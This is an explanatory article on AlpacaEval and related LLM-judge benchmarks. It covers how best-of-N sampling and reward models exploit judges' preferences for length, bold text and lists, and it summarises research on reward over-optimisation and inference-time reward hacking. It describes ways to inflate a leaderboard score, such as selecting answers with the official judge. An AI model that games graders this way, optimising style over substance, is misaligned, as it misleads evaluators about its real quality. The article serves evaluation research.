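# Best-of-N sampling and judge bias on AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks

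## How AlpacaEval scores a model, and what best-of-N sampling is

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark for language models that follow instructions. A second language model, the judge, compares the tested model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the score reflects how often the judge prefers the tested model. Researchers at Stanford University released the benchmark in 2023 as a quick substitute for human raters during model development.

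In best-of-N sampling, a developer generates N answers to each prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. AlpacaEval's judge receives only the answers the developer submits, so an entry made of the best of sixteen attempts is scored the same way as one made of first attempts. If the developer's scorer rates answers much as the judge does, selection will favour whatever the judge scores highly, which may be a better answer or just a longer and more neatly formatted one.

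### Why a language model does the grading

A request for a cover letter can't be scored with an answer key, as a multiple-choice test can. Metrics that compare an answer with reference texts also work poorly, because it is hard to collect references that cover all the valid answers (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). People can judge such answers, but 1,000 comparisons by crowd workers cost $300 and take about ten hours, compared with $13.60 and 24 minutes for the original GPT-4 judge, according to the project's documentation on PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page.

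The judge also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On roughly 650 instructions with four human ratings each, GPT-4 matched the majority view 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human rater. But a rule that always picks the longer answer reached 62.2% on the same data, so a judge could come within 3.5 points of a human rater by considering only length.

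AlpacaEval grew out of two earlier Stanford projects, the instruction-following model Alpaca and *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback so that researchers can test training methods cheaply. Developers on both projects needed a score they could recompute after every change to a model. AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the two answers being compared but did not correct for the judge's preferences about length and style, since human raters had shown similar preferences. According to Dubois and colleagues, this became a problem once AlpacaEval was used as a public leaderboard, because models could exploit these preferences in ways that human raters would probably not have rewarded.

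The 805 instructions come from five existing collections of prompts. They are mostly short, averaging 165 characters according to EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit that includes the benchmark. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* page describes them as mainly simple. AlpacaEval raised the limit on answer length from AlpacaFarm's 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to 2,000, so answers can differ much more in length.

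### One evaluation, step by step

The developer runs the model on all 805 instructions. For each instruction, the software puts the model's answer and a baseline answer, which the maintainers generated in advance, into a prompt for the judge. The order is random because judges tend to favour the answer that comes first. In the current version, the judge replies with a single token that names the better answer. The software uses the probabilities that the judge assigned to the possible replies, rather than just its choice, to calculate the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. The win rate is the average of this probability over all instructions, times 100.

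Dubois and colleagues write this as

$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

where *m* is the tested model, *b* the baseline, *x* an instruction, *z_m* and *z_b* the two answers, and *f* the judge's preference probability. The expectation is an ordinary average over the 805 instructions.

If a benchmark had only three prompts and the judge preferred the entry's answers with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the win rate would be 100 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 60%. Version 1 of the software counted only which answer won, so it would have recorded two wins and a loss, or 66.7%.

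A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the entry and the baseline turns a score of 60% into 40%. A score of 50% therefore means that the judge has no overall preference between the model and the baseline, not that half the model's answers are right. Correctness affects the score only to the extent that it influences the judge.

An example in the documentation on PyPI illustrates what can influence the judge's choice. The instruction is "How did US states get their names?", the model being scored is GPT-4, and the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo. A variant of the judge that writes out its reasons picks the baseline's answer, citing its bold headings and wider range of examples, and describes GPT-4's answer as accurate but less comprehensive. The benchmark records one number for the pair, which doesn't show how much the layout (the headings) and the content (the examples) each contributed.

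(Anyone who recomputes scores from the published files should know that they store the preference on a scale from 1 to 2, where 2 is a win for the entry, and that the win rate is the mean of that value minus one. One line of the documentation assigns the probability to the baseline's answer instead, which contradicts the formula next to it.)

### Version 1, version 2 and length control

The maintainers replaced both the baseline and the judge in January 2024.

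| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (January 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) |
| What each comparison yields | A win, a loss or a tie | A probability between 0 and 1 |

GPT-4 beat the old baseline 95.3% of the time, which left little room to rank better models above it. Against the new baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, the entry listed as GPT-4 had a win rate of 23.6% in March 2024. The win rate fell because both the baseline and the judge changed, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing which version of AlpacaEval produced it.

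In March 2024 the maintainers added the length-controlled win rate and made it the default. It uses a regression on the judge's preferences to estimate what the win rate would be if the entry's answers were the same length as the baseline's. The leaderboard kept publishing the raw win rate alongside it.

### Best-of-N sampling and the choice of selector

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt yields a different answer each time. Best-of-N sampling makes use of that variation. The developer draws N answers to a prompt, called candidates, and a scorer, called the selector, rates each one. The developer submits the candidate with the highest rating and throws the rest away. In symbols, the submitted answer is

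$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{i \le N}\; s(x, z_i)$$

where *s* is the selector's score. The model itself does not change.

Suppose the developer in the three-prompt example draws two more candidates for the third prompt, which the judge would prefer with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7. Submitting the 0.7 candidate instead of the 0.3 one raises the win rate from 60% to 73.3%. Whether the developer finds that candidate depends on the selector.

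**The selector is the judge.** The baseline's answers and the judge's prompt are public, so a developer can run every candidate through the official comparison and keep the one that scores highest. The software bases its random choices on the instruction, so a trial run presents the answers in the same order as the final one. Here *s* is the same function as *f*, and the developer maximises the quantity that the benchmark reports, prompt by prompt. Sixteen candidates for each of 805 prompts make 12,880 comparisons, equivalent to 16 full runs. A full run costs under $10 according to the documentation, so the whole search would have cost less than $160.

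**The selector is a reward model with preferences similar to the judge's.** A reward model is trained on preference data (pairs or sets of answers with labels for which is better) to score answers. Developers use reward models mostly in training, but they can also rank candidates. *S-SPPO* (2026), for example, uses PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters that compares two answers at a time, to sort a model's own outputs into winners and losers. The labels used to train a reward model often come from a model closely related to the judge. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) trains on UltraFeedback, a common dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, rated by GPT-4. A reward model trained on those ratings learns GPT-4's preferences, including any that are unrelated to content. A developer who selects with it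 may gain much of the benefit of selecting with the judge without ever calling the judge.

The selector can be independent of the judge. For a programming task, the developer could run each candidate against a set of tests. For a sum, they could check the result. Such a selector doesn't favor bold headings, so if it raises the win rate, the answers probably got better. But few AlpacaEval prompts allow such a check.

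In practice, selectors vary in how independent they are of the judge. A reward model trained only on human preferences has no direct link to GPT-4, but in AlpacaEval's own data the crowd workers picked the longer answer 64% of the time and the GPT-4 judge picked it 68% of the time, so selecting with either would favor longer answers. The answering model can also select by grading its own candidates, and it is less independent the more closely it resembles the judge.

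Best-of-N sampling differs from a training technique that also scores several answers. In *S-SPPO*, and in the method that Tsai and colleagues study, a scorer ranks several answers and the developer trains the model on the result. The trained model then submits a single answer per prompt. Because selection shaped the model before the test, its users get the effect too. With best-of-N at test time, users get the effect only if whoever runs the model for them also generates N answers and uses a selector.

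### Related benchmarks

Arena-Hard-Auto also has a judge compare an entry's answers with a baseline's. *AERO* (2026) describes a set of 500 prompts, a baseline that is usually GPT-4-0314, and an official correction for length and markdown formatting. The second version scores hard prompts and creative writing separately, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses it with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

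*PLC-DPO* (2026) describes MT-Bench as a set of 80 two-turn prompts, each with an opening request and a follow-up. The judge grades the answers from 1 to 10, and the score is the average over both turns.

### AlpacaEval in 2026

The leaderboard looks dormant. The last major update the project lists is the length control of March 2024. Ecosyste.ms, which mirrors data about open-source projects, recorded the last code change on 27 December 2024. In May 2026, the *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval* page on beam, a tracker of AI tools, listed the last commit as a year old and labelled the project stale. Both are second-hand sources, but they agree that the project is inactive, and there is no sign of later maintenance.

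The judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, is a more serious problem because OpenAI has been retiring it. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Deprecations* page that it would shut down a group of older model snapshots. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* said the list gave 23 October 2026 as the end date for gpt-4-1106-preview, although OpenAI had already switched it off on 26 March. A help page from the automation company Make, *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, supports the March date. According to that page, customers' requests will go to GPT-4.1 from then on, though the menu may still show the old name. Someone who ran AlpacaEval through a service like that could get scores from a different judge without noticing. EvalScope's page still listed the retired model as its default judge in July 2026.

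Researchers still use AlpacaEval, mostly to evaluate training methods, and in particular variants of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds its empirical study around AlpacaEval 2. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the length-controlled win rate as its primary metric. *AERO* does the same for its external evaluation, partly because Arena-Hard could not clearly separate its methods from the untrained starting point when the official style correction was on. AlpacaEval corrects only for length, so some of the differences it shows between methods may come from formatting.

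The name also covers several different tests by now:

- *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the standard judge, gpt-4-1106-preview.
- Tsai and colleagues, whose experiments date from 2024, use GPT-4o as the judge and compare against GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o also supplied ratings and model answers for the training, and they caution that this overlap affects how to read their gains.
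- *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) runs what it calls an AlpacaEval-style test against text-davinci-003, the baseline that the maintainers replaced in January 2024.
- *PLC-DPO* saves money by using only the first 200 instructions. The project's own analysis of version 1 found that 150 random instructions could tell most pairs of models apart, but the first 200 are not a random draw, and the models in that analysis were further apart than most competing training methods are.

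*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how close those methods can be. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, four existing methods have length-controlled win rates between 19.2% and 19.7%, and the new method reaches 22.7%. Qu and colleagues generated every method's answers with the same settings, so their comparison is fair in that respect. Settings may differ between papers, and with four methods within half a point of each other, even a weak selector applied to one of them could change the order.

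## What selecting the highest-scored answer does to quality and to bias

The judge selecting among candidates rates each answer as a whole, so keeping the top-rated one favours both better content and the style the judge prefers. How much the content improves depends on how widely the candidates vary in quality, compared with how widely they vary in whatever else the judge likes. A small statistical model shows how the gain in score divides between the two, and when selection makes the content worse.

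### Splitting the score

Suppose for now that the selector is the judge. Write the score it gives a candidate as

$$s = q + b$$

where *q* is the quality of the content and *b* is the judge bias. (Against a fixed baseline answer, a higher *s* just means a higher preference probability.) Measure *q* and *b* from the model's own average on that prompt, because selection works only on differences between candidates. If a model puts bold headings in every answer, the judge may reward the headings, but best-of-N sampling can't add to that reward.

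If *q* and *b* vary independently across candidates and are normally distributed with standard deviations *σ_q* and *σ_b*, the score is also normally distributed, with standard deviation √(*σ_q*² + *σ_b*²). On average, the highest of N scores exceeds the mean score by that standard deviation times *m*(N), the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *m*(N) grows slowly, from 0.56 for two candidates to 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 3.24 for 1,000.

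To divide the winner's score between quality and bias, we need the expected quality of a candidate whose score we know. For independent normal variables this is a fixed fraction of the score:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2}\, s$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version. Putting the expected top score in place of *s* gives the expected gains from best-of-N sampling:

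$$\Delta q = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\, m(N), \qquad \Delta b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\, m(N)$$

For illustration, suppose *σ_q* = 1 and *σ_b* = 2, so that candidates differ twice as much in bias as in quality.

| Candidates (N) | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Rise in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
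| 16 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

With sixteen candidates, selecting the highest-scored answer raises the score by 3.95, of which 0.79 is quality and 3.16 is bias. Selecting on quality alone would have raised quality by 1.77. Bias accounts for four times as much of the gain as quality because the shares are proportional to the variances (1 and 4), not the standard deviations (1 and 2).

In every row, an average of one fifth of the winning score is quality and four fifths is bias. Drawing more candidates raises the score but doesn't change this split. So in this model, a developer who increases N always gets better content on average, but bias increases four times as much as quality.

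The split can differ a lot between prompts. If a question is so easy that every candidate answers it correctly and fully, *σ_q* is close to zero and selection depends almost entirely on style. AlpacaEval's prompts are mostly simple, so this may be common there, although answers to simple requests can still differ in how useful they are.

### When quality falls or its gain vanishes

The model assumed that quality and bias are unrelated. If they have a correlation *r*, the expected gain in quality becomes

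$$\Delta q = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + r\,\sigma_q\sigma_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + 2r\,\sigma_q\sigma_b}}\, m(N)$$

The numerator is the covariance between quality and score. It is negative when *r* is below −*σ_q*/*σ_b*, which is −0.5 in the example. At *r* = −0.6 and N = 16, the score rises by 2.85 while quality falls by 0.22. This could happen if a model made more mistakes in its longer answers and the judge favoured length. A positive correlation increases the quality gain, from 0.79 when quality and bias are independent to 1.33 at *r* = +0.5. If bias varies less than quality, no correlation is negative enough to make quality fall.

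If quality and bias have a strong negative correlation, quality falls from the second candidate onward. Researchers usually report instead that quality improves for a while and then declines. That pattern depends more on the tails of the distributions than on the correlation.

Suppose *b* is heavy-tailed, so very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution. A few candidates then get enormous scores for reasons unrelated to content. With four candidates, such outliers are rare and the better answers tend to win. With thousands, the winner is nearly always an outlier, and since its bias alone was enough to win, its quality is no better than that of a random candidate. As the number of candidates grows, the quality gain therefore rises at first and then shrinks back towards zero, while the winning score keeps rising. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) report in *Inference-Time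 Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that reinforcement learning can also exploit heavy-tailed errors in a reward model.

Quality ends up below its starting point only if the candidates with extreme scores are worse than average, which a heavy tail alone doesn't guarantee.

### Random error in the score

A judge may also score the same answer differently on different occasions. This adds a third part to the score, *s* = *q* + *b* + *e*, where *e* is random error with an average of zero. The highest-scored candidate probably had a positive error, so its score overstates what it would get on another occasion. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

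If *e* has a standard deviation of 1 in the worked example, the winning score among sixteen candidates is now 4.33 above average, made up of 0.72 quality, 2.88 bias and 0.72 random error. When the judge scores the chosen answer again, the new random error averages zero because it played no part in the selection, so the expected score drops to 3.60. The bias remains because it depends on the answer's text, which hasn't changed.

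The same distinction applies to the faults of any selector. If a developer selects answers with a reward model and a judge then scores them, preferences specific to the reward model act like *e*. They make selection less effective but do not otherwise affect the benchmark score. Only preferences that the reward model and the judge share act like *b*. In general, if two scores *s* and *t* are jointly normal and a developer selects on *s*, the expected gain in *t* is the covariance of *s* and *t*, divided by the standard deviation of *s*, times *m*(N).

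A developer who selects with AlpacaEval's own judge gets little of this correction. Because a trial run repeats the final comparison, down to the order of the answers, most accidents of a single comparison will happen again. What would be luck with a reshuffled order works as bias here. (The winner's curse also applies to choosing the best-scoring of several versions of a whole model.)

### How often the winner wins, and how far it strays

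Two standard formulas describe best-of-N sampling without assuming normal distributions.

Draw N candidates and one more answer from the same model. If no two scores tie, each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score, so the best of the N beats the extra answer with probability

$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

The highest-scored answer outscores a fresh one 67% of the time with two candidates, 80% with four and 94% with sixteen. These percentages don't depend on quality, so a selector that rated answers by the number of commas would give the same 94% under its own scores. In the worked example, without random error, the chosen answer has better content than a fresh one about 72% of the time. The other 22 percentage points of its apparent advantage don't reflect better content.

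The 94% is not a prediction of an AlpacaEval score either. It compares a model with itself, not with the benchmark's baseline.

The other formula concerns how far selection moves the answers from what the model would normally write. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take answers from the new distribution and average the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. It is at most

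$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula above can be derived by ranking all the answers the model might give by score. An answer's position in that ranking, *u*, runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, but the best of N has density N*u*^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. The formula is the average of the logarithm of that density. It gives 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for N = 16 and 5.91 for N = 1,000.

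*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-N sampling picks the worse answer only if all N draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^N. The divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The win rate formula, N/(N+1), is also an upper bound when a tie counts as half a win. In the same example, the win rate never exceeds 75%.

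Repeated answers cause the discrepancy. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", a model may give nearly the same reply every time, so drawing more answers changes very little. For long free-form answers, where the model almost never writes the same text twice, both formulas are close to exact. According to Beirami and colleagues, if no answer has a probability above *δ*, N*δ* must be small for the win-rate formula to hold, and N²*δ* must be small for the divergence formula to hold.

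Best-of-N sampling can only return answers that the model could have written anyway, and it makes none of them more than N times as likely. A small divergence is therefore some evidence that the model has kept its abilities, as is sometimes claimed. But it can't show whether the content got better, because the divergence is the same whether the selector rewards accuracy or the number of commas.

### Over-optimisation: the experiments of Gao and colleagues

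Over-optimisation means selecting or training so hard on an imperfect score that the score rises while true quality stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation more strictly, requiring true quality to fall, but still treats the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues as its closest empirical forerunner.

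Measuring the effect with people would have required an enormous number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scored answer in each pair was labelled as the better one. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then ran best-of-N sampling, using a proxy to select the answer, and measured how the gold score changed. Most of the answers came from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters.

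The gold score rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. They chose this form from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it with up to 60,000 candidates, so the agreement at large N was a real prediction.

The q + b model explains the *α* term of this formula but not the −*βd*² term, which bends the curve down. Both *m*(N) and *d* grow roughly in proportion to √(log N), so with independent normal bias, quality rises in a straight line with *d*, though more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues also conclude that this kind of bias cannot explain the decline, and they attribute most of it to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better at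 any length, and strong selection then finds answers so long that the rule fails.

The N at which the gold score began to fall depended on the size of the proxy. The fitted curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and *β* became smaller as proxies grew, so the peak came at a larger N. A small change in *d* at the peak makes a large difference to N. For example, a hypothetical curve that peaks at *d* = 1.5 does so at about 25 candidates, and one that peaks at *d* = 2 does so at nearly 150. More training data for the proxy also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The peak came at almost the same divergence when a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the answers.

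An appendix gives results for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With thirty, the top answer was a muddled sentence about stirring liquids, with a gold score of −0.15, and with a hundred it was a description of a tornado, at −0.34. Between ten and a hundred candidates, the proxy's score for its top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90. Gao and colleagues warn that single questions don't follow the average trend neatly. Here, with 30,000 candidates, the top answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's.

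The study's main weakness is that its "true" score comes from another reward model. It measures how far a small model departs from a larger one of the same kind, but not how often the larger one misjudges human preferences. The models also date from 2022. Still, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in quality as a common trend in best-of-N sampling, and notes that averaging several reward models reduces the problem without removing it. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that larger N increasingly favoured candidates with overestimated scores.

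*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to training methods that use no separate reward model, such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. The win rates under GPT-4 also rose and then fell. Over-optimisation can therefore lower a model's AlpacaEval rank as well as inflate it. If a developer selects answers with a scorer other than the judge and optimises too far, the judge's score can fall.

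### When best-of-N fails: theory since 2024

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve. Later papers try to derive when the decline should happen.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how far best-of-N sampling falls short of a better way of answering the same prompt. Let true quality run from 0 to 1, let *ε* be the selector's typical error (the root mean square over the model's ordinary answers), and let *C* measure how rarely the model produces the answers that the better method would give. Once N is large enough relative to *C*, and up to a constant factor,

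$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The part divided by N shrinks because more draws make it likelier that a good answer is among the candidates. The part with √N grows because more draws also produce more answers that the selector badly overrates. Selection makes no answer more than N times as likely, so the mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most N times the usual *ε*², and its square root is at most *ε*√N. With *ε* = 0.1, this limit is 0.4 for 16 candidates. For 100 candidates it is 1, the full width of the quality scale, so the bound no longer guarantees anything about quality.

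Huang and colleagues also prove that the √N growth in their bound can't be avoided in the worst case. For any sufficiently small error and any N that isn't tiny, they can construct a case in which best-of-N sampling performs about as badly as the bound allows. In the normal model above, the selector's error does far less damage and quality never falls. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for large N, but it doesn't imply that a typical selector fails.

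In their experiments, the effect on accuracy depended heavily on the reward model that selected the answer. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote 8,192 candidate answers per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selecting with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary sampling, while selecting with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised it by 13.1%. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy with the smaller reward model rose by 3.3%, which is within the margin of error.

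Khalaf and colleagues use the same scale of positions *u* and consider the average quality of answers at each position. As N grows, the chosen answer comes from a narrower band at the top. Suppose the selector ranks answers well except in the top 5%, where it has the order backwards. The winner comes from that top group 19% of the time with four candidates, 56% with sixteen, and 92% with fifty. Khalaf and colleagues simulated this case with 60,000 answers to one prompt. With about fifty or more candidates, a softer rule that favors high-scoring answers but doesn't always pick the top one gave about 10% more true reward than taking the top score.

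According to their main theorem, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. It can therefore improve steadily, decline steadily, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. They describe the rise and fall as inevitable, but the theorem also allows steady improvement. They also state the theorem too broadly, for any bounded measure of true quality. If answers are very good around the middle of the selector's ranking, poor above that, and fairly good again near the 99th percentile, the curve can turn three times. The curve does turn at most once if quality rises and falls at most once along the ranking, which is probably the usual case.

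They also tested this on prompts from AlpacaFarm. The true score came from a reward model trained on human preferences, and the selectors were much smaller models trained on its labels, in some runs with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Some selectors produced the rise and fall in the true score. When a selector disagreed with the true score throughout, it was best not to select at all.

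The newest of these theories treats answers as simply right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, point out that best-of-N sampling succeeds exactly when the highest-scored correct candidate beats the highest-scored incorrect one. At small N the average scores of the two groups decide this. At large N the upper tails do. If both groups have normally distributed scores, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher average (*μ_c* > *μ_w*) but incorrect answers have the wider spread (*σ_w* > *σ_c*). The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

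$$N^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, *N\** is about 7. If theirs is 1.25, it is about 3,000. So a difference in spread too small to notice reliably from a handful of answers can determine whether sixteen candidates are too many or far too few. Yano and colleagues present *N\** as a rough scale for the crossover rather than the exact best N.

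Selection can go wrong even when the selector gives correct answers higher scores on average, if its scores for wrong answers vary more. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that the judge–truth gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, which limits the damage. Most AlpacaEval prompts have no single right answer, so the theory applies to them only by analogy.

A developer still has to decide how many candidates to draw. Khalaf and colleagues can calculate the best N, but only from a sample of answers whose true quality is known. Yano and colleagues don't need that sample. They fit two overlapping normal curves to the scores and assume that the group with the higher average is the correct one, which fails if the selector prefers wrong answers. Other researchers change the selection rule instead. For example, *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language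 Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) examines rules that guard against the worst plausible error in the reward. But a developer who selects with AlpacaEval's own judge and cares only about rank has no reason to use any of these methods, because drawing more candidates never lowers the leaderboard score, apart from random error.

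## Which features of style judges reward, and how selection makes them more common

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured which features of style GPT-4 and several reward models prefer. It then counted how often two of these, bold text and lists, appeared in the answers that best-of-N sampling selected.

### Removing one feature at a time

To separate the effect of style from that of content, Zhang and colleagues took answers from seven small open models and removed only one feature from each. They made 200 pairs for each of six features, and a judge or reward model compared the original answer with the edited one. A tie counted as half a win, so a judge unaffected by the feature would give the original a win rate of about 50%.

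The table shows the win rates (in %) of the version that kept the feature. GPT-4 Turbo is also AlpacaEval's judge. The other four judges are open reward models with 8 billion parameters each. An affirmative opening is a phrase like "Sure, here are five countries".

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | Skywork-Critic | Pairwise-model | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5 | 99.25 | 97 | 95.5 | 98 |
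| List | 75.75 | 88.75 | 93.5 | 68.5 | 50.5 |
| Emoji | 86.75 | 97.25 | 70.5 | 15 | 55 |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5 | 77.75 | 64.25 | 28.5 | 34.5 |
| Link | 87.25 | 75 | 84.75 | 64.5 | 27 |
| Affirmative opening | 88.75 | 85 | 47.75 | 59.5 | 28.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured the original version for all six features, and it preferred the stripped version in at most 2.5% of pairs. With lists, it called 53% of the pairs a tie. (The paper's own breakdown of wins, ties and losses for lists gives a win rate of 71%, not 75.75%. For the other five features the two sets of figures agree.)

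All five models favour bold text, so each of these reward models shares this preference with AlpacaEval's judge, and it counts as bias in the *q* + *b* model. The selector and the judge can disagree about emojis. FsfairX preferred the version with emojis in only 15% of pairs, so selecting with it would tend to discard emojis that the judge would reward. Zhang and colleagues note that this matches FsfairX's training data, in which the rejected answers contained slightly more emojis than the preferred ones.

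These win rates show which version a model scores higher, but not by how much. A reward model that added a hundredth of a point for bold text would still score the bold version higher every time if nothing else differed. The size of that bonus matters in best-of-N sampling because the candidates differ in many other ways.

### Preferred answers on AlpacaEval and in human votes

Zhang and colleagues also compared preferred and rejected answers in about 170,000 AlpacaEval comparisons covering 258 models. They did the same for about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The table gives the average length and the percentage of answers with each feature.

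| | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge: preferred | Rejected | Chatbot Arena, human votes: preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (words) | 325 | 239 | 192 | 160 |
| Bold text | 42.8% | 16.8% | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| List | 61.7% | 50.0% | 38.8% | 31.7% |
| Emoji | 1.99% | 1.40% | 0.73% | 0.62% |
| Exclamation mark | 23.3% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 15.8% |
| Link | 1.58% | 1.32% | 1.20% | 1.08% |
| Affirmative opening | 10.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 6.5% |

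Like the judge, the human voters preferred longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preferences are usually stronger and that people don't share its preference for emojis and links, but the figures only partly support this. The gap between preferred and rejected answers is clearly larger under GPT-4 for length and bold text, but larger among people for exclamation marks. Emojis and links were also slightly more common in the answers people preferred, although chance could explain much of these small differences.

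The AlpacaEval columns are also harder to interpret than the stripping test. Every pair includes an answer from the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and many entries lose most of their comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo therefore probably wrote a large share of the preferred answers, so the columns partly reflect its style.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate a preference for bold text with an AlpacaEval prompt that asks for the category of a news title. The baseline and a fine-tuned Gemma model both answered "Arts & Culture", and the judge chose the Gemma model's answer, which used bold text.

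The judge's instructions may matter too. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 rated answers separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Preferred answers had bold text only slightly more often than rejected ones (3.2% against 2.6%) and exclamation marks less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separate ratings draw the judge's attention away from formatting, but the comparison is inconclusive because bold text was rare in that dataset.

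### When formatting reverses a verdict

Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting influenced a judge's choice between answers that were not otherwise equally good.

GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Answer A explains the tangent function, sets up the equation and arrives at 148.51 metres. Answer B reaches the same result but defines its variables and uses more formal notation. GPT-4 preferred B. When the researchers put A's headings and key terms in bold without changing any words, GPT-4 preferred A.

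The mathematics didn't change between the two verdicts, so the bold text must have made the difference. The second verdict wasn't clearly wrong, though. Zhang and colleagues consider B slightly more rigorous, but its formulas are in LaTeX code, which is hard to read unless software converts it into normal notation. Both answers are correct, so a reader could reasonably prefer A even without the bold text. The example still shows that bold text can outweigh a small advantage the judge had already recognised.

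The other question asks what the last word spoken at the end of the world will be, and who will say it. Zhang and colleagues added bold text and numbering to the losing answer, and this verdict also reversed, even though the formatted version lacked an explanatory sentence that the plain version had. They chose both examples as illustrations and don't report how often such reversals happen.

### How judges weigh style against correctness

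In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed the judge's instructions in Arena-Hard-Auto to find out what explains a judge's overall preference. The judge had to state an overall preference and separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The researchers then measured how closely models' scores on each criterion correlated with their overall scores, averaging the correlations over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

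| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

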